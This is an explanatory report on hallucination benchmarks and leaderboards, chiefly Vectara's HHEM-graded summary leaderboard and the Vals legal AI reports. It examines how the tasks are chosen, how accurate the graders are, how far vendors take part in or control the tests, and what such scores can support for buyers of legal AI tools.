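# Vendor-participating benchmarks and hallucination leaderboards as evidence of AI reliability

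## What these tests are and why they exist

A hallucination benchmark tests how often an AI system makes statements that are false or unsupported by its source material. Testers give the system a fixed set of tasks, compare its answers with a standard they set beforehand, and report the result as a score. A leaderboard ranks several systems by their scores on the same benchmark. The systems run on large language models (LLMs), which are programs that generate text. Law firms, insurers and hospitals are among the buyers, and many of the scores they see come from companies that sell AI tools or sell testing services to AI vendors.

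A score depends heavily on the tasks used in the test. Writing for Thomson Reuters, a legal publisher with its own AI products, Alexander (2026) argues in *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* that readers learn little from a high score if the tasks do not capture how legal work unfolds. A score depends just as much on what the testers count as a hallucination, and testers do not agree on this.

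### Two faults under one name

People commonly use the word "hallucination" for two different kinds of error, and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of each. In the first, a system summarizes a news article reporting that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but writes that the agency rejected it. The summary is unfaithful because it contradicts its source document. In the second, a system with no source document claims that hunters drove the "Parisian Tiger" to extinction in 1885. The claim is factually false because no such animal ever existed.

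An answer can be true but unsupported by its source. The company Vectara publishes a hallucination leaderboard and HHEM, the detection model behind it. On the page for an open version of HHEM, Vectara suggests testing the model with "The capital of France is Berlin" as the source and "The capital of France is Paris" as the answer. HHEM flags the answer, which Vectara labels "factual but hallucinated". That verdict is right for a grounded task, in which the model must use only the document it has been given, but useless to someone who wants to know the capital of France.

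*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) states the two rules formally, using a reference text R and an answer split into separate claims.

- Under the faithfulness rule, the answer is a hallucination if R fails to support at least one claim.
- Under the factual-correctness rule, the answer is a hallucination if R contradicts at least one claim, or if at least one specific, checkable claim is untrue.

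The two rules give the same result for a correct answer with nothing added, a correct answer with a false detail added, and a wrong answer. But a correct answer with a true detail that R doesn't mention fails under the first rule and passes under the second.

This matters in practice because short reference answers leave out a lot. Valjakka and colleagues had a person label 900 answers to general-knowledge questions for factual correctness and compared the labels with those of automated graders. Graders that in effect applied the faithfulness rule mostly erred by marking correct answers as hallucinations. For most pairings of grader and answering model, the grader's labels for the same answers moved closer to the human ones once the researchers rewrote its instructions to specify factual correctness. Valjakka and colleagues therefore warn that results from different hallucination benchmarks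 may not be directly comparable. Some recent definitions leave out truth altogether. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes a scheme in which a response is judged only by whether it is supported by the text supplied to the model or by what the model should have met in training.

A lawyer needs both a true statement of the law and an authority that supports it. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts a response as hallucinated if it is factually wrong or cites a source that does not support its claims. By this definition, a tool has hallucinated if it correctly reports a constitutional right to same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a real case about police questioning, as the authority.

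Sellers have used "hallucination" more loosely. Magesh and colleagues quote one Thomson Reuters executive who seemed to mean only invented cases, statutes and regulations, and another who meant any response that sounds plausible but is completely false. A buyer who reads "hallucination-free" in an advertisement cannot tell which meaning the seller intends. The narrower meaning also excludes what may be the worse error, citing a real case for a proposition it doesn't support. Anyone who looks up a fabricated case will find that it doesn't exist, but this error goes unnoticed until somebody reads the case. Magesh and colleagues made that argument against the vendors in 2025, and by August 2026 Alexander was making it for Thomson Reuters.

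### Why sellers of legal tools said they had solved the problem

The vendors based their confidence on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a document store and then writes an answer from what it found. An LLM on its own can use only its training to answer a question such as when the Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, and for an obscure case it may give a plausible but wrong year. A RAG system looks the case up in a legal database and passes the record to the LLM, which uses it to write the answer.

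Legal publishers already owned large, carefully edited databases, and a system that writes only from real law seemed unable to make law up. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, a start-up that Thomson Reuters later bought, said its CoCounsel assistant did not make up facts. A Thomson Reuters executive said in early 2024 that retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) had reduced hallucinations in the company's Westlaw research tool to nearly zero. According to Magesh and colleagues, who collected these statements and later tested several of the products, none of the companies had published evidence for them.

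An exchange with LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI shows a flaw in the inference. Magesh and colleagues asked the tool for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten. It offered a case with a genuine citation, but a different judge had written the opinion, and hardly any later court had cited it. In the narrowest sense the answer was free of hallucination, because the link led to a real document.

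Searching for law is also harder than searching for a date. Most retrieval systems look for similar wording, which does not show whether a higher court has since overruled a case or whether the case is binding in the user's state. Even when the system retrieves the right document, the LLM may instead apply a more common rule from its training data. RAG reduces the chance of error, but tests are needed to measure by how much.

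### Why buyers want somebody else to do the measuring

By February 2025, Legaltech Hub, a firm that analyses the legal technology market, listed over 80 AI legal assistants in its directory. The figure comes from Vals AI, a US company that evaluates AI systems and worked with Legaltech Hub on the first Vals Legal AI Report (VLAIR). Vals called the market confusing and opaque. Many of the products did the same jobs, and a law firm could compare their quality only by running several side by side on its own work.

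Few firms can afford to test these tools themselves. Vals estimated that for its own study of five tools and a group of lawyers, collecting the answers by hand would have taken about 100 hours, and one person would have needed more than 400 hours to score them. A firm that did this work would have to repeat it, because the products keep changing; Magesh and colleagues saw Lexis+ AI's answers shift during their study. Vals wrote of lawyers suffering from "pilot-fatigue". Firms that can pay for a trial do not necessarily share the results. Paul Weiss, with annual revenue above $2 billion, evaluated the legal assistant Harvey internally and published no figures.

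Magesh and colleagues found that legal AI companies disclosed little about the models inside their tools and reported no benchmark results. LexisNexis's terms of service forbade automated querying, so customers who wanted to test its tool had to type in questions one at a time.

Lawyers have a professional reason to want error rates. Most US jurisdictions have adopted rules that require competence and the supervision of non-lawyers' work, and the New York State Bar Association's task force on AI has said that lawyers have a duty to understand the risks of the tools they use. Vals' *VLAIR* on legal research (October 2025) counted over 370 reported instances worldwide of court submissions in which AI had produced invented citations or incorrect legal analysis. A lawyer who does not know how often a tool errs can either trust it blindly or check every citation by hand, which uses up most of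 the time the tool was supposed to save.

The same need exists outside law. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* says that many organisations rely on the company's leaderboard to decide which models are least likely to hallucinate. Vectara is describing the influence of a product it sells, but the demand is easy to believe. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, accompanied draft guidance in January 2026. It says that automated benchmarks can be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but that they cannot meet every objective of an evaluation.

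### Who controls the test

Four arrangements have developed to meet this demand, and they differ in who chooses the tasks, who grades the answers and who decides whether to release the results.

In the simplest kind of test, a vendor evaluates its own product. Thomson Reuters does this with CoCoBench, a set of legal tasks that *Why Legal AI Needs a New Standard* (Alexander, 2026) introduced to the public in May 2026. A vendor knows its customers' work and can see inside its own system, so such a test may be very well informed. But Rumman Chowdhury, head of the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, criticised the practice in a keynote, saying that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", as reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*.

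Vectara is a vendor that ranks other companies' models on its hallucination leaderboard. It gives each model several thousand articles and tells it to summarise each one using only the text. Vectara's own grader, HHEM, then scores every summary for consistency with its article. Vectara also chose the articles and wrote the instructions. It has no obvious stake in whether Google's model beats OpenAI's, but it does have a stake in readers believing that hallucination is a serious problem and that HHEM measures it well, because it sells access to HHEM and to a companion product that corrects hallucinations. The post announcing the current leaderboard ends by offering both. The leaderboard measures only faithfulness to the supplied article, so a model could top it and still be a poor source of facts when it has no document to work from.

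A specialist testing company can also evaluate products with the vendors' agreement, as Vals did for both of its 2025 legal reports. Law firms supplied the questions, and the vendors did not see them in advance. Vals lists this condition and the vendor's explicit approval among the core tenets of the series. The terms of participation allowed a vendor to withdraw its product before publication. Vals disclosed in both reports that it had a customer relationship with at least one participant.

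Finally, outsiders can run a test whether or not the seller agrees. Magesh and colleagues, a team from Stanford and Yale, wrote or selected their own legal questions, registered them publicly before the test, and published what they found about LexisNexis's and Thomson Reuters's tools. They could publish without permission, but they needed access to the products. Thomson Reuters turned down three requests for access to its Westlaw research tool and granted it only after the team had released its first results. Such reluctance is common among AI firms, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), and it limits what outsiders can find out.

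Only the Stanford study is an audit in the strict sense. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, usually against a set standard. Independence is the hardest of these requirements to meet. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) takes it to mean that evaluators use their own judgement about methods and interpretation, and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the means of testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which covers safety and security practices at the leading AI companies, would add mandatory disclosure of financial ties and standard terms of engagement, so that a company cannot seek out a lenient auditor. An independent audit is therefore a test in which the tested company does not control the tasks, grading or publication.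 The other three arrangements are vendor-participating benchmarks, which a seller of AI tools runs, pays for or agrees to join.

That is a wide category, and the tests in it should not all be treated alike, because taking part in a test is different from controlling it. In an example from Adan and colleagues, Kenya's AI Safety Institute, an evaluator, built tasks for an international testing exercise in 2025, but there is no record that it ran any of the models. In the Vals reports, the separation between participation and control helps the reader, because the vendors took part without choosing the questions or marking the answers. They still had a say over whether their own results appeared, which is enough to compromise independence on Adan and colleagues' definition, however careful the grading. Independence does not make a test good, since an outsider can pick unrepresentative questions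 or grade the answers badly, and a vendor can do both jobs well.

Buyers, courts and regulators all need to know what they can infer from a good score. A buyer wants to know which product to choose and how much of its output will still need checking. A court may have to decide whether a lawyer acted competently in relying on a tool or, in a suit between competitors, whether an advertised accuracy claim was misleading. Magesh and colleagues point to US false-advertising law as a real legal risk for these companies. A regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission, which has warned firms about AI claims that lack scientific support, has to judge whether a published number counts as support. All three have to extrapolate from the questions tested to the questions that lawyers and other users will ask.

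## How the tasks are chosen

Any test covers only part of the work a buyer has in mind, so someone has to choose which part. Vectara chose summarising, while Vals asked law firms to choose the tasks. Both had sensible reasons, but either choice could change scores by more than the gaps between many of the ranked products.

### Summarising an article

For its leaderboard, Vectara uses a fixed prompt to have each model summarize articles that the company does not release. A model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that HHEM scores below 0.5, the threshold for counting a summary as hallucinated.

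Under the prompt, the model must write a concise, factual summary using only information in the passage, without inferring anything or drawing on what it already knows. It must output the summary alone, keep the passage's tone, and stay within 20% of the original's length. If the text is missing, unreadable, irrelevant or insufficient, the model may decline, but only with the sentence "I am unable to summarize this text."

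The ban on inference makes the task stricter than ordinary summarising. One of Vectara's sample articles, a news feature on panic attacks, says that two to three percent of Americans have panic disorder. A summary that turned this into "millions of Americans" would break the rule, although the arithmetic is sound. A lawyer might want that strictness, but someone who wants a readable digest probably would not.

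The length limit for summaries varies widely with the length of the article. The articles run from 50 words to about 24,000, according to DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*, a software agency's description of the project, so the limit ranges from ten words to about 4,800. A long summary can contain hundreds of statements that might be wrong, but it counts once in the final rate, the same as a ten-word summary.

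The refusal sentence makes the task a little easier, and fairer. Without it, a model that received a garbled page would have to break the format or make something up. Vectara leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate and reports them separately through the answer rate.

Vectara explained why it chose summaries on its project page, a copy of which, from 12 August 2025, is in Ecosyste.ms' *hallucination-leaderboard*. Answers to open questions are hard to grade by machine because outsiders do not know exactly what text a developer used to train a model, and a grader that could judge any answer without a source would itself need to have solved the hallucination problem. When a model summarises an article, the grader only has to compare the summary with the article. This is a good argument for summarising as a measurable task. Vectara also called it a good analogue for how truthful models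 are overall and a good indicator of their accuracy in RAG systems, where the model in effect summarises search results. Those broader claims need evidence from tasks other than the one the leaderboard tests.

### From news stories to technical manuals

Until late 2025 Vectara used 1,000 short documents, mostly news stories from the CNN/Daily Mail corpus. In the old prompt, Vectara told the model to stick to the passage and asked for a summary "covering the core pieces of information described". The prompt set no length limit and gave no wording for a refusal. Vectara computed every model's rate on the 831 documents that no model rejected. At least one model rejected each of the other 169, usually because a stray word had set off a content filter.

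By August 2025 these stories had become so easy to summarize that they no longer separated the better models. Ecosyste.ms lists 25 models with hallucination rates below 2%. GPT-5, set to high reasoning effort, had a rate of 1.4%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo, more than two years older, had 1.9%, a difference of about four summaries across 831 articles. Mockingbird-2-Echo, one of Vectara's own models, ranked fifth at 0.9%.

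Vectara cited this bunching at the top when it replaced the set. The new set has over 7,700 articles, of which Vectara classes 3,792 as low complexity and 3,939 as high. The articles cover ten subjects, including sports, medicine, law and finance, and are up to 32,000 tokens long. Tokens are the word fragments in which LLMs process text.

Vectara gives the panic-attack feature as an example of an easy text. Its example of a hard text is a passage from a processor's reference manual that explains how the chip reads a row of input pins to decide how to start up. Pins 0 to 4 set the order in which the chip tries its boot modes, pins 5 to 7 are reserved, and pins 8 and 9 matter only if the chip starts over a network. A summary that swaps two of these groups is false, and general knowledge is little help in catching the mistake. The passage also refers to several tables that it does not include,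 and a model may guess at their contents.

Hallucination rates were higher on the new set, in some cases several times higher. The table compares the rates Vectara reported when it launched the set with the same models' old rates, where available.

| Model | Old set (August 2025) | New set (late 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% (high reasoning effort), 4.9% (minimal) | above 10% |
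| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | above 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | above 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% (original), 7.7% (May 2025 version) | above 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not yet released | above 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not yet released | 13.6% |

Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest model, did not make Vectara's list of the 25 lowest hallucination rates, which included only models that had summarised at least 95% of the articles. Google's much lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite came first, though more than 40 models had ranked ahead of it on the old leaderboard. Vectara has maintained the leaderboard since, and by May 2026 it covered more than 100 models, according to DEV.co.

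Vectara changed the prompt when it introduced the harder articles, and it seems to have changed the grader too, since the old list used HHEM 2.1 and DEV.co gives 2.3 as the current version. The jump therefore does not mean that the models got worse, and it does not isolate the effect of harder articles. The new set gives better evidence of that effect, because every article in it gets the same prompt and grader. Vectara found consistently higher hallucination rates on the high-complexity articles than on the low-complexity ones, and rates generally rose with length. The obvious explanation is that models hallucinate more on harder articles, unless HHEM wrongly flags more summaries when the text is long or technical.

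Reasoning seems to increase hallucination only for some models on some texts, if it does so at all. In the new results, the models above 10% were mostly ones that work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning could plausibly raise the rate because a model that thinks about a text may add conclusions of its own, which Vectara's rules forbid even when the conclusions are right. But the old results show no consistent effect. GPT-5 did better with high reasoning effort than with minimal effort, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same rate with extended reasoning (4.5%) as without it (4.4%). The original version of DeepSeek-R1 did far worse than DeepSeek-V3 (3.9%), which answers without long deliberation.

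Vectara published the old documents and the models' summaries. It withholds the new articles so that developers cannot tune their models to them. But without the articles, a hospital or law firm cannot check whether they resemble its own documents, and outsiders cannot recompute the hallucination rates.

Other test makers publish some of their tasks and hold back the rest, which lets them look for signs that models were tuned to the public ones. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on the public and private questions in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, its benchmark of factual knowledge. The scores correlated at 0.991, and the models did very slightly worse on the public questions. If developers had been training on those questions, the models should have done better on them.

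### What a summary cannot test

Vectara's leaderboard always gives models the right article to summarise. It therefore tests the writing step of RAG but not the search step, and doesn't measure how models respond when a search fails.

Vectara also never gives the models users' questions, which can contain false premises. When the Stanford team asked Lexis+ AI about the opinions of a judge who never existed, a good answer had to contradict the person asking. Vectara's instruction is the same every time and contains no premise that could be false. The refusal sentence covers unusable text, not false premises.

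HHEM also doesn't detect omissions. It checks whether the article supports what the summary states, so a summary of a drug trial can pass even if it leaves out the side effects. That omission may badly mislead someone who reads only the summary.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests what models answer from memory. It put 6,000 questions on 42 topics to a range of models, with no documents or search tool, and told them to answer only if they were confident. GPT-5, on its high setting, got 39% right, the joint highest score. On 81% of the remaining questions, it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or an admission that it didn't know, so it answered about half of all the questions wrongly. By comparison, GPT-5 on the same setting hallucinated in 1.4% of its summaries of Vectara's news stories.

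Neither figure is GPT-5's "real" hallucination rate. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and they tried each one on leading models to make sure that the final set was hard enough. Vectara did something similar when it retired a set on which too many models scored well. Artificial Analysis did it again in version 1.1 by removing questions that had become too easy, and it warned that most models' lower scores reflected the new question set and no decline in the models. (Some models cope well even so: Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on the revised set, at 4%.)

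Filtering for difficulty is reasonable if the aim is to rank models, since a test that every model passes can't rank them. But by choosing how hard the tasks are, the test makers also set the general level of the error rates. A buyer who sees a 3% or 13% error rate on a leaderboard cannot expect the same rate in office work.

### Tasks that law firms proposed

Vals began with the buyers. Vendors and law firms did not agree on where generative AI had most to offer, so before its February 2025 report Vals asked the participating firms which jobs they wanted to see the tools attempt. After some revision the list had eight entries:

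- extracting data from documents
- answering questions about documents
- summarising documents
- redlining, which means marking up changes to a contract
- analysing transcripts
- building chronologies
- research in EDGAR, the US securities regulator's database of company filings
- legal research

The firms then wrote the test, contributing over 500 samples with questions, source documents, ideal answers and criteria for judging whether an answer was correct. Most samples came from firms in the Am Law 100, a ranking of the largest US law firms by revenue.

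Vals wanted work that lawyers really do, rather than what it called "contrived academic tasks" and law-school exercises. It has a good case for this, since some of the questions came with documents of 100 to 900 pages, which few academic test writers would have. The drawback is that the tasks lean towards the work of large commercial firms. The results should carry over less well to public defenders or tenants' lawyers, who deal with different documents and questions.

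Even within one task, scores depend on which questions the firms sent. The data extraction test had 30 questions on 29 documents, and most required one piece of information from one document. Every tool could copy out the assignment clause of an agreement, because each agreement had a section with that name. Another question required all text on disclaimers of warranties, which was spread across three clauses, and no tool found all three. If the firms had sent more questions like this, every vendor's extraction score would probably have been lower.

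Most of the eight tasks supply the tool with the documents it needs, as Vectara's does. Searching is central only to EDGAR research and legal research, and Vals moved legal research out of the February report into a separate study. Vals said the subject deserved more depth, and added in October that both scrutiny of AI in legal research and the number of products built for it were growing. These are fair reasons, but the February report still concluded that legal AI tools have value for lawyers without testing legal research, where invented cases are the main worry.

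Vals also tested each product only on tasks the vendor had designed it for, and let vendors sign up task by task. Testing a contract tool on building chronologies, which it was never meant to do, would tell us little. But lawyers sometimes use products for tasks they weren't designed for, particularly when a chat box will accept any question, and the scores don't measure how well the products perform then. Two products may also have been tested on different tasks. The February report has scores for Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel on four of the seven tasks and for Harvey's assistant on six, so their averages across tasks are not comparable.

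### Two hundred research questions

For the October 2025 study, Vals consulted the firms again, along with practising lawyers and law librarians, about which kinds of research question come up most in private practice. The firms supplied 200 questions of ten types on US law, with reference answers and the authorities a good answer should cite. Some questions are narrow, such as one about the new threshold amounts under a named rule of the commodities regulator, which all the participants answered correctly. Others need a wide search, such as how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application form for financial assistance.

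Each question came with a hint about where to look. A question about a Supreme Court decision, for example, ended with the instruction "Search federal case law to answer this question." Vals added the hints because some of the legal products have jurisdiction filters, which a user would normally set. The hints make the test easier, because working out which body of law governs a problem is often the first step in researching it and a common place to go wrong. Vals acknowledges that the hints may have kept it from fully testing the products' ability to find sources.

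Vals sent each question as a single prompt with no follow-up, which probably made the test harder than real use. One question asked whether California law allows rescission or treble damages "if a sponsor sells through an unlicensed broker". The firm that wrote it meant securities, but some of the AI products answered as if it were about real estate. A lawyer using the product would have noticed the misreading and corrected it in a sentence. The lawyers in the comparison group could not get clarification either, but they understood the question.

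Vals concedes that single prompts are not quite realistic. They also fit poorly with its principle of testing products as their makers intended, because Vals left out the products' workflow features, which are built-in routines for jobs with several steps. Vals thinks a specialist workflow would have produced a much better result on surveys of all 50 states. But single prompts gave every product the same input and kept the operator's skill from affecting the result. In a long conversation, a model may also build on an early mistake, which a one-question test cannot show.

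Only 14 of the questions required the law of more than one jurisdiction. Participants scored 14 points lower on these, on average, than on the others. Since these questions make up 7% of the set, they lower the overall average by only about one point. If half the questions had been of this kind, the drop would have been about seven points, which is more than the four-point gap between the best and worst AI products in the study. A firm that advises national employers faces such questions constantly, so the published averages overstate the performance it should expect.

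ChatGPT, the only general-purpose product in the study, was also the only participant whose scores did not fall on the multi-jurisdiction questions. More of these questions could well have put it ahead of the specialist legal products, though 14 are too few to predict that reliably. ChatGPT was more accurate than the legal products' average on five of the ten question types, less accurate on four and equal on one, so a different but equally reasonable mix of types could have favoured either side.

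The test also favours questions with a settled answer, because the firms had to write the answers beforehand. Vals notes that legal research questions do not always have a fully correct answer that can be written in advance, and that answers change with the law. For example, the reference answer to the hospital question gave the position in March 2025, when three states had such a rule, and included a note that Colorado's would lapse on 1 July. By the time Vals collected the products' answers, in the first three weeks of July, only two states had one. The study also excluded research to support a particular side of an argument, which is much of what litigators do.

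None of the questions was meant to mislead, but two did so by accident because their hints named the wrong jurisdiction. Vals corrected one and ran it again. It discovered the other only after the vendors had closed their access, so it dropped that question, leaving 199. The lawyers and three of the four AI products had spotted the error in the dropped question and answered under the right law, but the fourth product had missed it. Vals called this interesting but thought it fairer to disregard an unintended trap. Dropping one question for that reason is defensible, but it removed the study's only evidence on how the products handle a false premise.

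### The same models on four tasks

The effect of a task is hard to isolate by comparing different organisations' leaderboards, because the graders, dates and model versions also differ. Google published a cleaner comparison in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), which ran 15 models through four tests of factual accuracy, all scored by automated graders.

In the grounding test, models write long answers based on a supplied document, so it is the closest to Vectara's test. In the parametric test, they answer without outside help. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) gives the example of who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. In the search test, every model gets the same web search tool, and the questions usually take several steps to answer. For one question, the model must identify three boxers from their Olympic records and add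 up their birth years. In the multimodal test, models answer questions about pictures, such as the genus of a butterfly in a photograph.

The table gives the accuracy of five of the models on three of the tests, with each model's rank among the 15.

| Model | Grounding | Search | Parametric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% (1st) | 63.9% (13th) | 63.2% (2nd) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% (2nd) | 60.0% (15th) | 30.7% (9th) |
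| GPT-5 | 69.6% (3rd) | 77.7% (2nd) | 55.8% (5th) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% (4th) | 83.8% (1st) | 76.4% (1st) |
| o3 | 36.2% (14th) | 74.8% (4th) | 57.1% (4th) |

The margins of error are about two points either way, so the order of second, third and fourth on grounding is not meaningful. Gemini 2.5 Flash beats OpenAI's o3 by 34 points when the models are given a document but loses by 15 when they are given a search tool, and both gaps are well outside those margins.

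Google built this test, and a Google model has the highest overall score, so some suspicion is reasonable. But a bias towards Google's models would not explain why two of them lead on grounding yet rank 13th and last on search.

Google's figures also help explain Gemini 3 Pro's poor showing with Vectara. It scores five points below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro on grounding but 20 points above it on search. A firm that wanted a model to report faithfully on its own contracts could reasonably choose the older one, but that model would serve its lawyers less well for research on the open web. Cheng and colleagues caution that a model can excel at summarising a document and still struggle to answer factual questions from memory. This makes it hard to accept Vectara's belief that summarising is a good analogue for truthfulness in general.

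## Who grades the answers, and how well

A score also depends on who decides whether an answer is wrong. Vectara uses a small model built only for grading. Vals used a general-purpose LLM in February 2025, then a panel of lawyers and law librarians in October. All of these graders make errors, and the published scores include those errors.

### How HHEM reaches a verdict

HHEM takes two texts, a source and a statement to check against it, and returns a score from 0 (no support from the source) to 1 (full support). Vectara lists sample scores on its page for the open version of the model. With "I am in California" as the source, the statement "I am in United States" gets 0.65. When the two are swapped, the score drops to 0.13, because someone in the United States could be in any state. If the source says that Mark Wahlberg was a fan of Manny, the statement that Manny was a fan of Mark Wahlberg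 gets 0.05, although the words are the same.

On the leaderboard, HHEM gives each summary a single score, which doesn't show which sentence was at fault. Vectara's cut-off is 0.5, so a summary at 0.49 adds as much to a model's hallucination rate as one at 0.01. A higher cut-off would catch more hallucinations but would also fail more sound summaries. At a cut-off of 0.65, for example, the open HHEM would narrowly fail the California statement, even though it is about as safe as an inference can be.

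The model has improved a good deal since its first release. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* gives the example of a short text about the film *Boyhood* that names neither its director nor its writer. A summary that named both scored 0.98 with the first open version and 0.26 with HHEM-2.1.

Vectara now ranks models with the commercial HHEM-2.3, but outsiders can download only HHEM-2.1-Open, which misses many more hallucinations. Vectara compared the two on RAGTruth, a collection of LLM outputs in which people have marked the hallucinations. HHEM-2.3 caught at least 76% of the hallucinated news summaries at every source length, while the open version never caught more than 38%. The open version's median score for hallucinated summaries was at least 0.64, high enough to pass.

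Vectara has a commercial reason to publish that comparison, but the open model's weakness is believable, since Vectara's page for that model reports much the same figure. Anyone who checks the leaderboard with this free model is using a much worse grader, and its errors may well explain any difference in results.

### HHEM against human readers

The best evidence on HHEM's accuracy comes from studies in which people read the same summaries. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) collected human labels for 660 summaries from the old leaderboard, written by ten models from 66 passages. To avoid spending annotators' time on obvious cases, the team, which included many Vectara staff, ran five automatic detectors over the summaries and kept the passages that produced the most disagreement among them.

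Eleven annotators marked the hallucinations, and at least two read each summary. They labelled a hallucination "benign" if it was unsupported by the passage but true or reasonable, "questionable" if people might disagree about whether it was a hallucination, and "unwanted" if it was clear and unwelcome.

Bao and colleagues measured the detectors by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hallucinated summaries a detector catches and the share of sound ones it passes. Random guessing would score 50%. HHEM-2.1 scored 55.7% and its open version 51.4%. The best detector, GPT-4-Turbo, scored only 57.7%.

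Those poor results are due in large part to how the team picked the passages. When five detectors split three to two over a summary, either two or three of them must be wrong. A collection of such cases will pull their average accuracy towards 50%, however good they are on ordinary text. HHEM-2.1-Open was one of the five. Bao and colleagues warn that the results hold only for hard samples.

The human annotators also found these summaries hard to label. Bao and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. When annotators worked alone, agreement was sometimes as low as 0. After they discussed their differences, it rose to 0.75 for the "unwanted" and "consistent" labels, but it was only 0.58 when they also had to distinguish "questionable" cases.

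*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tested the open HHEM on FaithBench and on three collections that, unlike FaithBench, had not been selected for disagreement. HHEM's balanced accuracy was 76.6% on summaries by models from before ChatGPT, 69.4% on summaries of meetings, 64.4% on RAGTruth's summaries and 52.6% on FaithBench. Its average was 65.8%, compared with 77.4% for GPT-4o with its best prompt. HHEM was the smallest model tested, but it beat several others.

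HHEM also did much better on FaithBench, at 66.7%, when the researchers split each summary into claims and had it score them one at a time. The leaderboard instead has HHEM score each summary as a whole.

The same team, from Vectara and the University of Waterloo, then built a better grader, an LLM judge called FaithJudge. Before it grades a summary, it is shown nine other summaries of the same article in which human annotators have marked the hallucinations. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, FaithJudge flagged 322 of FaithBench's 396 unwanted cases and passed 176 of the 203 consistent ones, for a balanced accuracy of 84%.

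That figure leaves out the 151 benign and questionable summaries. Tamber and colleagues report 77.6% when those are counted as hallucinations. The errors a grader has to catch can be very small. In one case, a news story described a chemical as "reportedly carcinogenic", and Grok 3's summary left out "reportedly".

FaithJudge is limited because it needs human-marked summaries of every article it grades. Using it on Vectara's new set would first require people to mark summaries of all 7,731 articles.

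A grader can misjudge many summaries and still rank the models correctly if its mistakes are spread evenly across the models. This seemed roughly true in 2024. Bao and colleagues found that the leaderboard's ranking largely matched the ranking by human graders, and both had GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-3.1-70B as the top three when only unwanted hallucinations counted.

The 2025 comparison was less favourable. Tamber and colleagues found that, of the 45 possible pairs among ten models, the HHEM leaderboard put 16 in the opposite order from the human annotators, against six for FaithJudge. Some of the 16 disagreements may be due to the choice of articles, because the annotators read only the hard ones while the leaderboard covers the whole set. The human order also depends on which hallucinations are counted. In the 2024 labels, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the fourth-fewest summaries with unwanted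 hallucinations but tied for seventh when questionable and benign ones were included.

### Evidence from outside Vectara

Vectara staff took part in all of the work above. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), by Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues at Amazon and Carnegie Mellon University, introduces TRIVIA+, a set of LLM answers to questions about supplied documents up to 94,000 characters long. The paper does not test HHEM, but its results are relevant to automatic detection in general.

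The best detector on TRIVIA+ was the simplest, an LLM judge (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) with a carefully written prompt. It caught 82% of the hallucinated answers. But 40% of the answers it flagged were not hallucinated, and only 74.9% of its verdicts were right.

All the detectors did worse on long documents. Chen and colleagues measured this with F1, which combines the share of hallucinations a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The judge's F1 fell from 0.72 on documents of 1,000 to 5,000 characters to 0.62 on longer ones. A smaller model that the team trained for the job dropped from 0.70 to 0.50.

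If HHEM has the same weakness, it could account for some of the leaderboard's higher hallucination rates on long articles. Vectara has some evidence that HHEM-2.3 doesn't have it. On summaries from one dialogue collection, the model's balanced accuracy was 78.5% for shorter sources and 78.2% for longer ones. But the cutoff for "longer" was 4,608 characters, which is under a thousand words, while the leaderboard's articles run to about 24,000 words. It is therefore still unclear whether HHEM-2.3 has the weakness on the longest articles, where it would matter most.

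Chen and colleagues also found two ways a detector can look better than it is. Some test sets consist of hallucinations that researchers told a model to write, and these are easy to spot. The specially trained detector had an F1 of 0.996 on one such set, but no detector reached 0.7 on naturally occurring hallucinations. Other tests use an LLM to decide which answers are hallucinated. One LLM-based detector had an F1 of 0.93 against LLM labels but only 0.69 against human labels. A buyer given an accuracy figure for a detector should therefore ask where the hallucinations came from and whether people or an LLM labelled them.

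Human labels also contain errors. The 18 annotators for TRIVIA+ had two rounds of training, but each was right only about 77% of the time. When two agreed, they were right 89% of the time, which is a strong argument for having more than one person read each answer. Chen and colleagues collected up to six labels where annotators disagreed.

### What grading errors do to a hallucination rate

Two properties of a grader determine how far its mistakes distort a rate. Sensitivity is the share of hallucinated answers that it catches, and specificity is the share of sound answers that it passes. The published rate mixes correct flags with false alarms:

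observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

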